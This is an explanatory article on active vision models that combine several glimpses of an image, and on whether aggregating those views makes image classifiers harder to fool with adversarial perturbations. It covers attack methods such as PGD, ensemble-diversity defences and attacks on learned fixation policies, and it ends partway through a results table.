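# Combining several fixations in active vision models, and whether it makes image classifiers harder to attack

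## What does it mean for a classifier to look at an image several times?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs a label such as "fox" or "dog". Most classifiers are passive models, which process the whole image at once in a single pass through the network. An active vision model instead takes several partial views of the image, called glimpses, each centred on a fixation point. It then combines the glimpses into one prediction, a step called aggregation. The design borrows from the human eye, which has sharp vision only in a small central area, the fovea, and moves that area around a scene a few times a second.

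Researchers built such models mainly to save computation. The computation a passive network needs grows with the number of pixels in the image, while the computation for a glimpse depends only on the size of the glimpse. Interest in security came later. An attacker can compute a change that is too small for a person to notice but switches the label a classifier gives an image. If a model takes several different views, a change that works on one might fail on the others. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the model makes and combines its views.

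### One image, four glimpses

A model might be allowed four glimpses of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each 96 by 96 pixels. The photograph has 50,176 pixels and a glimpse has 9,216, so one glimpse covers about 18% of the image. Four glimpses cover at most about 73%, and less if they overlap.

The model has to choose its first fixation point before it has any information about the image. Some models start at the centre or at a random point. Others start with a glance, in which they shrink the whole image, here to 96 by 96 pixels, and pass the blurry copy through a network to estimate roughly where the useful parts are. Say the glance leads to a point 90 pixels from the left edge and 70 from the top, near the fox's head. The model cuts out a 96 by 96 pixel square centred on that point. An encoder, which is an ordinary image network, turns this crop into a feature vector, a list of several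 hundred numbers. Many models mix the crop's position into the vector, since the pixels alone don't show where in the image the crop came from.

Next the model updates its evidence. In the version of the loop by Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, a recurrent network (one that takes its own previous state as an input) keeps a running state h and at each step computes

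hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, gₜ)

where gₜ is the feature vector of glimpse number t. A small second network takes hₜ and outputs the next fixation point, perhaps over the fox's tail, and the cycle repeats. After the fourth glimpse a classification layer converts the final state into logits, one raw score per class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Mnih and colleagues fixed the number of glimpses in advance. A model can also have a stopping rule that ends the loop early on easy images.

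Most glimpse models are variations on this loop. They differ in what a glimpse contains, how they choose fixation points and how they aggregate the glimpses, and each of these differences can affect how hard the model is to attack.

### What a glimpse contains

The simplest glimpse is a plain crop, which keeps the original pixels inside a square and discards everything outside it. Mnih and colleagues used a stack of crops for their harder tasks: several squares with a common centre, each twice as wide as the one before, all shrunk to the size of the smallest. If the smallest square were 96 pixels wide, a stack of two would give the model the sharp crop around the fox's head and a 192-pixel-wide square with the same centre at half the resolution. Their own models used smaller squares, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, on 60 by 60 images, so each glimpse contained 432 numbers, compared with 3,600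 in the full image.

A retina-like resampling does the same thing smoothly. The sample points lie close together near the fixation point and spread out with distance from it, so the resampled photograph appears to bulge around that point. *LLMind*, a framework for vision-language models (systems that take in images and text together), uses this kind of foveated sampling to work with a limited number of pixels, without retraining.

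A log-polar map also changes the coordinates. A point at distance r and angle θ from the fixation point moves to (log r, θ), so the ring between 6 and 12 pixels from the centre takes up as many rows as the ring between 48 and 96. Rotating the fox around the fixation point then shifts it along the θ axis of the map, and enlarging it shifts it along the log r axis. Convolutional networks handle shifts well because they apply the same small filters everywhere in an image.

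Of these four, only the plain crop keeps the original pixel values, and only if the model doesn't enlarge the crop to fit its encoder. The other three average or interpolate between neighbouring pixels. That can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation even if the model takes just one view, so a robustness gain from a retina-like model may have nothing to do with the number of glimpses.

### Who chooses the fixation points

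A fixation policy is the rule for choosing fixation points. A fixed policy uses the same points for every image. For instance, if the four 96-pixel glimpses of the fox sit in the four corners, they don't overlap, but they miss a cross 32 pixels wide through the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to place their subject. A random policy draws new points each time. A learned policy computes them from what the model has received so far.

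Learning a policy takes a detour. Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error. Mnih and colleagues' model draws its next fixation point at random from a bell curve around the policy network's output, and ordinary gradients do not pass through a random draw. They therefore trained the policy with REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning. The model runs through its glimpses and receives a reward R of 1 if the final label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

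Σₜ (R − bₜ) ∇ log π(lₜ | hₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the fixation point lₜ, and bₜ is a baseline, the reward that a separate estimator predicted at that stage. Fixation points that led to a better result than predicted become more likely, and the others less likely. The encoder, the recurrent network and the classification layer still learn from the labels in the usual way.

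How well a learned policy works depends on how it is trained. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of a range of policies inside its system, AdaptiveNN, on clean images from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The reinforcement-learning policy was the most accurate, and its lead was clearest when the model had few glimpses. Two other ways of training the policy, which replace the random draw with a smooth approximation, did hardly better than random positions.

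Whether the policy still chooses fixation points at random after training also matters to an attacker. AdaptiveNN samples them during training but always uses the centre of the distribution at test time, so the same image produces the same glimpses on every run.

Everything so far is hard attention, in which the encoder receives only the crop. The word "attention" more often refers to soft attention, in which the network computes features vᵢ for every region of the image and takes a weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, with weights aᵢ that add up to 1. A common network design splits a 224 by 224 image into 196 small squares, so the sum has 196 feature vectors. The network processes every square, and even one with a tiny weight contributes a little to the sum. Under hard attention, a pixel outside the crop has no effect on that glimpse's features. It may still influence where the model looks if the policy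 uses a glance, and attacking a model through its policy raises separate difficulties with gradients.

### Combining the glimpses, or picking one

Suppose the four glimpses of the fox produce these logits, in a model with only two classes.

| Glimpse | Fox | Dog | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (head) | 2.0 | 1.0 | fox |
| 2 (tail) | 2.0 | 1.0 | fox |
| 3 (flank) | 1.5 | 1.0 | fox |
| 4 (paws) | 0.5 | 2.5 | dog |
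| Average | 1.5 | 1.375 | fox |

Averaging the logits gives fox by a narrow margin, and a majority vote gives fox by three to one. If the dog logit of glimpse 4 rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the average for dog increases to 1.625 and averaging now gives dog, but the vote is still three to one for fox. The drawback of voting is that a glimpse that barely favours fox counts as much as one that strongly favours it.

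A recurrent state is more flexible, because the network learns how much each glimpse should count given the earlier ones, so the order of the glimpses can matter. AdaptiveNN keeps a grid of features for the whole scene as its state, and adds each glimpse's features to the grid positions near where they came from.

Some models use only the most confident glimpse, so they don't combine evidence at all. When converted into probabilities, glimpse 4's scores give dog 88%, while the most confident of the other three gives fox 73%. The model therefore answers dog and ignores the three glimpses that favoured fox. This may still be sensible on clean images, where a confident glimpse has usually landed on the object. But the argument that several views should outvote a fooled one doesn't apply to these models, because a single wrong glimpse decides the answer if it is the most confident.

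### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Mnih and colleagues tested their model on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each glimpse covered 8 by 8 pixels, too small an area to hold a whole digit. With one glimpse at a random place, the model got 42.85% of the test digits wrong. Two glimpses reduced the error to 6.27% and six to 1.29%, about the same as the 1.35% of a simple network that received the full image. A seventh glimpse didn't help. The recurrent state therefore does combine evidence from different glimpses. But the comparison has no model with six random glimpses, so we can't tell how much the choice of location contributed.

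A second experiment is more relevant to robustness. The researchers placed a digit in a 100 by 100 image among eight fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, their model had an error rate of 10.83%, against 16.51% for a small convolutional network. They suggested that the glimpse model can ignore clutter by not looking at it. Researchers who later studied attacks hoped for the same benefit, but random clutter is a weaker test than clutter designed to mislead the model by someone who knows how it works.

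Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, moved from toy digits to house numbers in street photographs. They added a glance, in which a context network uses a low-resolution copy of the image to place the first glimpse. On a test with pairs of digits in a noisy image, this network cut the error from 7% to 5%. They kept its output away from the classification layer, so the glance can change where the glimpses fall but supplies no direct evidence for the label. Otherwise, classifying from the blurry copy would have been easier for the model than learning from its glimpses.

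They also averaged over whole runs of the model. Because the policy samples its fixation points, each run on the same image can take a different path. Averaging the log probabilities from several runs lowered the error on whole house numbers from 5.1% to 4.4%. Adding a second model that reads the digits from right to left lowered it to 3.9%, slightly better than the 3.96% of the best convolutional network at the time. The gain from averaging was measured on images that had not been attacked, but later work would try this kind of averaging over random paths as a defence.

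These early models did not scale well. Wang and colleagues retrained both to search for certain digits among six to ten scattered over a 224 by 224 image, and success rates generally stayed at or below about 20%. AdaptiveNN, built from similar small components for this test, reached roughly 90%. GFNet and FALcon are two other glimpse models from the same line of work. Researchers have since attacked both with perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers.

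The ImageNet version of AdaptiveNN follows the loop closely. It takes a glance at a 288 by 288 pixel image, then up to four glimpses of 112 by 112. After each step, a value network estimates how much further glimpses would improve the result, and the loop stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Users can change the threshold to trade accuracy against computation without retraining. Built on DeiT-S, a mid-sized transformer, AdaptiveNN classifies 74.2% of the validation images correctly from the glance alone. One glimpse raises that to 79.6%, two to 81.0%, three to 81.8% and four to 82.2%.

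In other words, the model reaches most of its accuracy before the first real fixation. Unlike Ba and colleagues, Wang and colleagues let the glance feed into the state from which the model predicts. Regions the model never fixates can therefore affect its prediction, and a perturbation spread over the whole image can reach the prediction without passing through any of the chosen crops.

Wang and colleagues report that AdaptiveNN matches the accuracy of the best passive DeiT-S, 81.6%, with 5.4 times less computation. That baseline processes larger images of 384 by 384 pixels; compared with the same network at 288 by 288, the saving is still a little over threefold. Their 17 benchmarks range from bird species and road signs to chest X-rays, robot control and comparisons with human gaze. None involves an adversarial attack, so these results don't show whether AdaptiveNN is robust to one.

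### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen so that the classifier mislabels the altered image x + δ. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm. The perturbation is more harmful because it shifts thousands of pixels slightly, all in directions that favour the wrong class.

To compare attacks fairly, researchers set a perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and a norm, which measures the size of the change. Under the L∞ norm, no single colour value may change by more than ε. A typical ImageNet budget is 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by that much at once. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed ε. The fox picture has 150,528 colour values (three per pixel). On a scale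 from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 3 lets the attacker shift all of them by about 2/255, switch just nine of them from black to full brightness, or do anything in between. A patch budget instead limits the area, so the attacker may paint anything, but only inside, say, a 32 by 32 pixel square, which is about 2% of the fox picture.

An L∞ perturbation is present in every crop, wherever the model looks, but a small patch may fall inside only one of the four.

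The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training uses gradients to change a network's parameters so that its loss, the measure of its error, goes down. PGD leaves the parameters alone and uses gradients to change the image so that the loss goes up. For an L∞ budget each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

Here L(xₖ, y) is the loss on the current image given the true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives how the loss changes as each colour value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a value that starts at 120 can rise by 1 per step until it reaches 124, where it stays as long as its gradient is positive. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed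 length, and for a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels inside it. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the procedure several times.

Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. PGD searches for a damaging perturbation but may miss one that exists, so robust accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. More steps, more restarts or a better-designed attack can only lower this limit. A high robust accuracy may therefore result from either a robust model or a weak attack.

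In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients through all of it. For a glimpse model, the gradients run from the prediction back through the aggregation, the encoder and each crop to the full image. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and tries it on the target, hoping that both make similar mistakes. Surviving a transfer attack is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box attack, especially when the other model is a passive network that always processes the whole image. An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test. It is the relevant standard for any model with unusual parts, because such parts can produce obfuscated gradients, which send PGD in useless directions and make the model look robust when it isn't.

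The best-established defence against perturbations of this kind is adversarial training. At each training step the procedure runs PGD against the current model and then updates the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the classifier. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The method is expensive: ten PGD steps per update mean roughly eleven times the computation of normal training. It usually costs some accuracy on clean images as well, and protection against one kind of budget carries over only partly to others, so a model trained against faint L∞ changes can still fall to a patch. Nothing prevents anyone from training a glimpse model in this way too. A comparison between a glimpse model with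 adversarial training and a passive model without it would therefore reveal little about the glimpses.

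## Why might combining several views weaken an adversarial perturbation?

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) gave an early argument that looking at only part of an image can undo an attack. They perturbed images until ordinary classifiers failed on the whole picture, then ran the same classifiers on a crop of the perturbed picture, which restored most of the lost accuracy. They did not build a glimpse model, but they suggested that one like Mnih and colleagues' might be more robust too.

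Their explanation is that a network responds almost linearly to small pixel changes near an image of an object that it recognises. They also argue that although networks learn to recognise objects that move or change size, this tolerance does not preserve the effect of a perturbation that moves or changes size.

### Networks are nearly linear around a recognised object

A linear classifier computes a score w'x by multiplying each value in the image x by a weight in w and adding up the results. Adding a perturbation e changes the score by w'e. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, pointed out that this change can grow with the number of pixels even if no single pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and the attacker shifts each of the fox picture's 150,528 colour values by 1/255 in the harmful direction,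 the score changes by about 0.59. Random shifts of the same size typically change it by about 0.0015. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

Luo and colleagues tested whether AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG respond linearly to perturbations of ImageNet images. They gave each network the perturbation on its own and compared the resulting score with the change in score that the perturbation caused when added to the image. The two numbers would be equal for a linear classifier, but they were unrelated. Close to the original image, however, the score changed almost linearly as they scaled up the perturbation. Predicting the score from this local linear trend gave errors orders of magnitude smaller than assuming that the network is linear everywhere.

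Luo and colleagues also found that the perturbation's position mattered. When they kept only the part on the object, it reduced accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation did. When they kept only the part on the background, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. They attribute this to the networks' rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Where an object keeps many units active, the network acts as a chain of linear steps. A large perturbation switches units off, so the network's response is no longer linear.

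There is also evidence against the linear explanation. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of image space, and its slope changes at every border between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these borders and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more borders than a random direction does. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The finding is compatible with that explanation if most of the changes in slope are slight, because a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight. But the linear approximation seems less reliable in the directions that attackers use.

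### What a crop does to the perturbation

By a foveation, Luo and colleagues mean cutting out a region and resizing it to the network's usual input size. This operation, T, is itself linear, since each pixel of the result is a weighted average of original pixels. If the network is also linear nearby, the score after the crop splits into two terms:

w'T(x + e) = w'T(x) + w'T(e)

The term w'T(x) is the evidence from the clean object as it appears in the crop. Networks train on objects in many positions and sizes, so this term should be about as large as w'x, and may be larger if the crop removes clutter. The term w'T(e) is what remains of the perturbation's effect. The attacker chose e so that its pattern of lighter and darker pixels lines up with the weights in the original view. The crop moves and stretches that pattern, and if the pattern changes sign every few pixels, even a small shift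 can ruin the alignment.

Suppose the fox score exceeds the dog score by w'x = 2.0 on the clean image, and the perturbation adds w'e = −2.1 to that margin. The total is −0.1, so the network classifies the image as a dog. After a crop, the clean term might be 1.9 and the perturbation term −0.4, which gives a margin of 1.5 and makes the classification fox again.

The argument only works if the network's tolerance to cropping is imperfect. If a crop never changed the network's scores for any possible image, it wouldn't change them for the attacked image either, and the perturbation would keep its full effect. Luo and colleagues claim that networks learn from training to tolerate changes in things that look like objects, and that a perturbation doesn't look like one. When they measured how much the crop changed each term, the perturbation's contribution changed more than the clean score did,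 as they had predicted.

### How much accuracy came back

The main experiment used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels (top-5 accuracy). For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network fail on the whole image. The results below are for perturbations found with L-BFGS, an optimisation method.

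| Network | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked, object crop | Attacked, saliency crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The object crop uses a bounding box that a person drew around the object, which a deployed model would not have. The saliency crops are more realistic. A separate model predicts which parts of the picture stand out, the classifier runs on three crops centred on those parts, and the researchers average the scores. The attack did not target the saliency model, so the crops were still well placed.

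These figures overstate the recovery, because the attack stopped as soon as the network failed. In the fox example, the perturbation was just 0.1 stronger than it needed to be. A crop that weakened it from −2.1 to −1.8 would restore the right answer and count as a full recovery. Luo and colleagues therefore also tried perturbations of a fixed size, averaging 5.3 brightness steps per pixel, which they judged to be invisible. AlexNet's accuracy then rose from 11.7% on the whole image to 54.0% with the object crop and 49.9% with the saliency crops. This improvement is large but far from a full recovery, since AlexNet gets 81.9% on clean object crops.

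They also measured how much larger a perturbation must be to make the network fail on the crop as well. Their text gives a factor of about 5 for L-BFGS perturbations and 5 to 8 for perturbations built from the sign of the gradient, but their table gives 8 to 26 and 3 to 6. With either set of figures, the crop made the perturbations several times weaker.

Averaging contributed much less than changing the view, which limits what this says about combining views. The researchers computed the perturbation for the object crop, again at the fixed size, and then shifted the crop slightly. A single shifted crop raised AlexNet's accuracy from 10.4% to 33.0%, and averaging ten shifted crops raised it only to 36.3%. About two of those last three points may be unrelated to the attack, since averaging also gained two points on clean images. Averaging did more with large crops of the whole picture, where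 going from three crops to ten raised accuracy from 40.2% to 47.8%, but the first three crops had already added 28 points.

The other finding is that crops can be attacked like any other image. When Luo and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for the object crop itself, AlexNet's accuracy on that crop fell from 81.9% to 1.8%. Shifting the crop brought accuracy back to 76.8%, and pasting the perturbed object back into the full picture gave 75.1%. So the protection came from a mismatch between the view the attacker had planned for and the view the network received. Luo and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a system can switch to another crop at test time, but switching only helps if the attacker can't prepare for the new crop. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes how attackers pool gradients from different models to find perturbations that also work on models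 they have never seen. They could pool gradients from different crops in the same way to prepare for several crops at once.

### Averaging views when the attacker knows all of them

Combining views might still help against an attacker who knows every view and plans for all of them together. If each view responds linearly, a short calculation gives the size of the benefit.

Suppose there are two classes and K views. The margin m is the lead of the true class over the other one, and it is the same in every view. For each pixel of the full image, the gradient gₖ gives how fast the margin of view k falls as the attacker changes that pixel. Pixels outside the crop have a gradient of zero. A perturbation δ reduces the margin of view k to m − gₖ·δ, so the average margin becomes

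m − g·δ, where g = (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

The attacker succeeds once g·δ reaches m. With a budget of ε, the most that g·δ can reach is ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of g. The smallest budget that works is therefore

ε = m / ‖g‖\*

The dual norm depends on how the budget is measured. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, so the dual norm is that sum, the L1 norm. Under an L2 budget, the best move is along g, and the dual norm is the ordinary length of g. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same relation for a single linear classifier, where the distance to the decision boundary is |w'x| divided by the length of w.

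For example, suppose the margin is 0.02 in every view, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each view's gradient covers 100 pixels and has magnitude 0.01 at each, so its L1 norm is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and its L2 norm is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. To attack a single view, the attacker needs an L∞ budget of 0.02, about 5/255, or an L2 budget of 0.2.

If the model averages four views that don't overlap, the gradient g covers 400 pixels, but its size at each is only 0.0025 because each pixel affects just one of the four views. The L1 norm of g is still 1, so the attacker still needs an L∞ budget of 0.02, and averaging adds no protection. Perturbing more pixels by the same amount doesn't increase the L∞ norm of the perturbation, but it does increase the L2 norm. The L2 norm of g falls to 0.05, so the L2 budget the attacker needs doubles to 0.4.

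The gain is larger if the attacker can only reach one of the views. That view supplies a quarter of the average, so the attacker must lower its margin by 0.08 instead of 0.02, and the change per pixel rises from 0.02 to 0.08. An attacker using a small patch is in this situation. If the model votes instead of averaging, it is sometimes possible to prove that a patch can't change the answer.

When views overlap completely, by contrast, their gradients can partly or fully cancel. Suppose all four views cover the same 100 pixels, but each gradient has a random sign at each pixel. All four signs agree with probability 1/8, exactly three agree with probability 1/2, and they split evenly with probability 3/8. The average gradient then has a size of 0.01, 0.005 or 0 at each pixel, so its expected size is 0.00375 per pixel and its expected L1 norm is 0.375. Dividing the margin by this norm gives an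 L∞ budget of about 0.053, or roughly 14/255. If the four gradients are identical instead, their average is the same as any one of them, and four views are no harder to attack than one.

| Arrangement | L∞ budget needed | L2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Four separate views | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Four separate views, attacker confined to one | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Four overlapping views, random signs | about 0.053 | about 0.4 |
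| Four overlapping views, identical gradients | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Real gradients will usually fall somewhere between random and identical. If all the gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine similarity of ρ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions), the L2 budget grows by a factor of

√( K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) )

Correlation between the views' gradients limits how much adding views can help. If the gradients are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), four views double the budget. If ρ = 0.5, four views raise it by only 26%, and no number of views can raise it by more than 41%.

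### Why real views share their weaknesses

The calculation assumes that margins are equal, that responses are linear and, in the favourable cases, that gradients are unrelated. Assuming equal margins simplifies the calculation, though averaging can do harm if only one view contains the evidence for the right label. The other two assumptions matter more. Researchers have studied them mostly in ensembles, which run several networks on one image and pool their predictions, but the same averaging formula applies to glimpse models.

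Networks trained separately on the same data tend to fail on the same perturbations. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute this to non-robust features, faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. An ensemble's gradients therefore aren't automatically unrelated, and researchers have tried to train ensembles to make them so.

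Pang and colleagues proposed ADP, which trains the members of an ensemble to differ in the scores they give to the wrong classes (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, 2019). Another method, GAL, makes the members' gradients point in different directions, because models whose loss rises in the same direction share more adversarial examples (*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, 2025). Neither method worked well when Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With perturbations limited to about 8/255, 60% to 70% of those that fooled one ADP member also fooled another. For two of the three GAL members, the figure was above 80%.

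Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, works on the features directly. For example, it perturbs a picture of a truck until a hidden layer of one network produces nearly the same values as it does for a picture of a cat. The picture still looks like a truck to a person, so the change contains the non-robust cat features that this network relies on. DVERGE then trains the other networks to label the perturbed picture as a truck, which pushes them to rely on different features. Only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one network in a DVERGE ensemble fooled another.

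Yet Yang and colleagues describe the ensemble's accuracy under white-box attack as "still quite low". The linear example shows how low transfer and low white-box accuracy can occur together. If four views don't overlap, a perturbation for one has no effect on the other three, so transfer is zero. But an L∞ attacker who targets all four together needs the same budget as for one. Low transfer therefore protects against an attacker who targets the wrong view, but it is little evidence of protection against one who targets them all. Adding adversarial training to DVERGE gave better clean accuracy and better resistance to transfer attacks than adversarial training alone, but worse resistance to large white-box perturbations. Yang and colleagues think this is because diverse non-robust features take up limited network capacity that robust ones could use.

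Networks are also non-linear, so gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may line up a short distance away, and an attack with many small steps will find the place where they do. *TRS* (2021) uses a smoothness constant β, the largest rate at which a network's gradient can change as the image changes. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its β is 0. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how often a perturbation transfers between two networks. Both bounds depend on β and on how similar the gradients are, so perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth, meaning that β is small.

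The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 include an ensemble trained only to make its networks' gradients perpendicular. TRS also penalises the largest gradient near each training image, to make the networks smoother. The table gives robust accuracy under white-box attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.5/255 and 5/255.

| Ensemble | One gradient step, 0.02 | 50 PGD steps, 0.01 | 50 PGD steps, 0.02 |
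|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble with perpendicular gradients looks fairly robust against a one-step attack, but a fifty-step attack with half the budget reduces its accuracy to zero. TRS ranks last of these four against the one-step attack and first against PGD, so testing only the one-step attack would have given a misleading ranking. Even TRS loses most of its accuracy at 5/255, a modest budget for images this small. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also re-examined ADP, and Yang and colleagues cite it when they call ensembles of this kind "highly non-robust". Reducing transfer between members was still one of the two main aims of research on ensemble training in 2025, according to *Learning from Peers* (2025),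 though newer methods often combine it with adversarial training.

Probability arguments can make ensembles look safer than these results suggest. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers a majority vote among different models that fit the data about equally well. If the models fail independently, the vote's chance of failing falls exponentially with the number of models, and the paper derives similar bounds for weakly correlated failures. For example, if five models each failed independently on 20% of attacked images, the majority would be wrong on about 6%. Independence is plausible when the attacker computed the perturbation on some other model. An attacker who optimises against all five searches for perturbations that make them fail together, so their failures are no longer independent.

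He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested such an attacker against a combination of three detectors of adversarial images. The attack had to fool the classifier without setting off any of the detectors. The average L2 change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, about 60% more. The linear formula gives 73% more for three perpendicular gradients, although detectors are not quite the same as views. Some of the detectors had different weaknesses. Perturbations that evaded one of them evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, but a joint attack still evaded all three with a small change.

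A glimpse model has less variety than an ensemble in one respect, since the same encoder, with the same weights, usually processes every view. He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, a defence with this design. It runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The researchers followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together, checked each candidate against the full defence, and succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 change was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the undefended classifier and 0.95 for a classifier that only reduced the colours. On MNIST it was 4.76, compared with 1.38 undefended and 3.86 with reduced colours alone. On both datasets, reducing the colours accounts for most or all of the extra difficulty, and comparing several versions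 adds little.

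## How do you attack a model whose input depends on where it looks?

The calculations so far assumed a fixed set of crops that the attacker knew in advance and planned for. In a glimpse model with a learned policy, the image determines where the model looks, so when the attacker changes the image, the crops may change too. PGD still runs on a model like this, but the gradient it follows can leave out part of the perturbation's effect.

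### Two ways for a pixel to affect the prediction

Take a model with a single glimpse. The policy computes a location l = p(x) from the image x, the crop is g = G(x, l), and the loss L depends on g. Changing the image can alter the pixels inside the crop, and it can also move the crop. The chain rule has one term for each effect:

dL/dx = (∂L/∂g)(∂G/∂x) + (∂L/∂g)(∂G/∂l)(∂p/∂x)

The first term is the gradient that PGD follows on any classifier, and it is zero for pixels outside the crop. The second multiplies how far the location moves when a pixel changes (∂p/∂x) by how much the crop's contents change when the location moves (∂G/∂l).

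A plain crop has integer coordinates. If the policy outputs 90.3, the model rounds it to 90, and a nudge to 90.31 produces the same crop. So ∂G/∂l is zero everywhere except at rounding points such as 90.5, where the crop jumps by a whole pixel and the derivative doesn't exist. The second term therefore vanishes, even though moving the crop may matter a great deal. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) gives this property of the crop as the reason simple backpropagation can't train these models. *FoAViS* (2026), a model with four glimpses, still trains its learned policy with a policy-gradient term.

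Some models place the crop at fractional coordinates and interpolate between pixels, which makes the second term non-zero. But that term is a local slope, so it only describes the effect of sliding the crop by a fraction of a pixel. It doesn't contain the information the attacker wants, which is what happens when the crop lands on a different object 100 pixels away.

When a model takes several glimpses, each location depends on the earlier glimpses, so redirecting one can change all the later ones. The first of the four fixation points in *FoAViS* is always the centre of the image, so an attacker can redirect only the other three.

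### A small change that moves the glimpse

Suppose the model looks at whichever of two regions in the fox picture the policy scores higher. Region A scores 0.51 and contains the fox's head, where fox leads dog by 2.0. Region B scores 0.49 and contains undergrowth, where dog leads by 1.0. If the attacker raises B's score by slightly more than 0.02, the model looks at B and answers dog.

This can take a very small change to the image. If the gap between the scores depends linearly on the image, with a weight of 0.001 on each of the 150,528 colour values, the attacker can close it by shifting about 5,100 of them, or about one in thirty, by one brightness step each.

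An attack that records the fixation points on the clean image and holds them constant can't find this perturbation, because it keeps testing region A however the scores change. If the budget allows it to lower the fox's lead there by at most 0.8, the attack will fail and the image will be counted as safe.

An attack that holds the fixation points constant can also appear to work but fail against the real model. With a larger budget, the attack might turn the lead in region A into −0.1, while the altered pixels also lower A's score from 0.51 to 0.48. The real model then looks at B. If B contained the fox's tail instead of undergrowth, the model would answer fox, because it no longer uses the crop on which the attack succeeded. Testers therefore have to rerun the complete model on every perturbed image, including the policy that selects the fixation points.

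*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) includes an attacked picture of a goldfish that FALcon labelled correctly when it started near the fish's head and incorrectly from the other starting points shown. The paper suggests that a defender could correct predictions by choosing safe fixation points. An attacker who can influence that choice could also push the model towards unsafe ones.

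*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an experiment in which the researchers fixed the model's gaze at each of 49 points in a grid and ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an L∞ budget of 0.004 (about 1/255). Accuracy improved when they used the best point for each image. The experiment measures how hard the model is to fool at each point, but the attack isn't designed to change which point the model uses.

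### Sometimes half the gradient is enough

An attacker doesn't always need the second term. In *Saccader*, Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) attacked two hard-attention models through the classification network alone. The models were their own Saccader and an adapted version of DRAM, by Ba and colleagues. They used up to 300 PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 2/255 on 3,906 ImageNet images. They also ran SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients.

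| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
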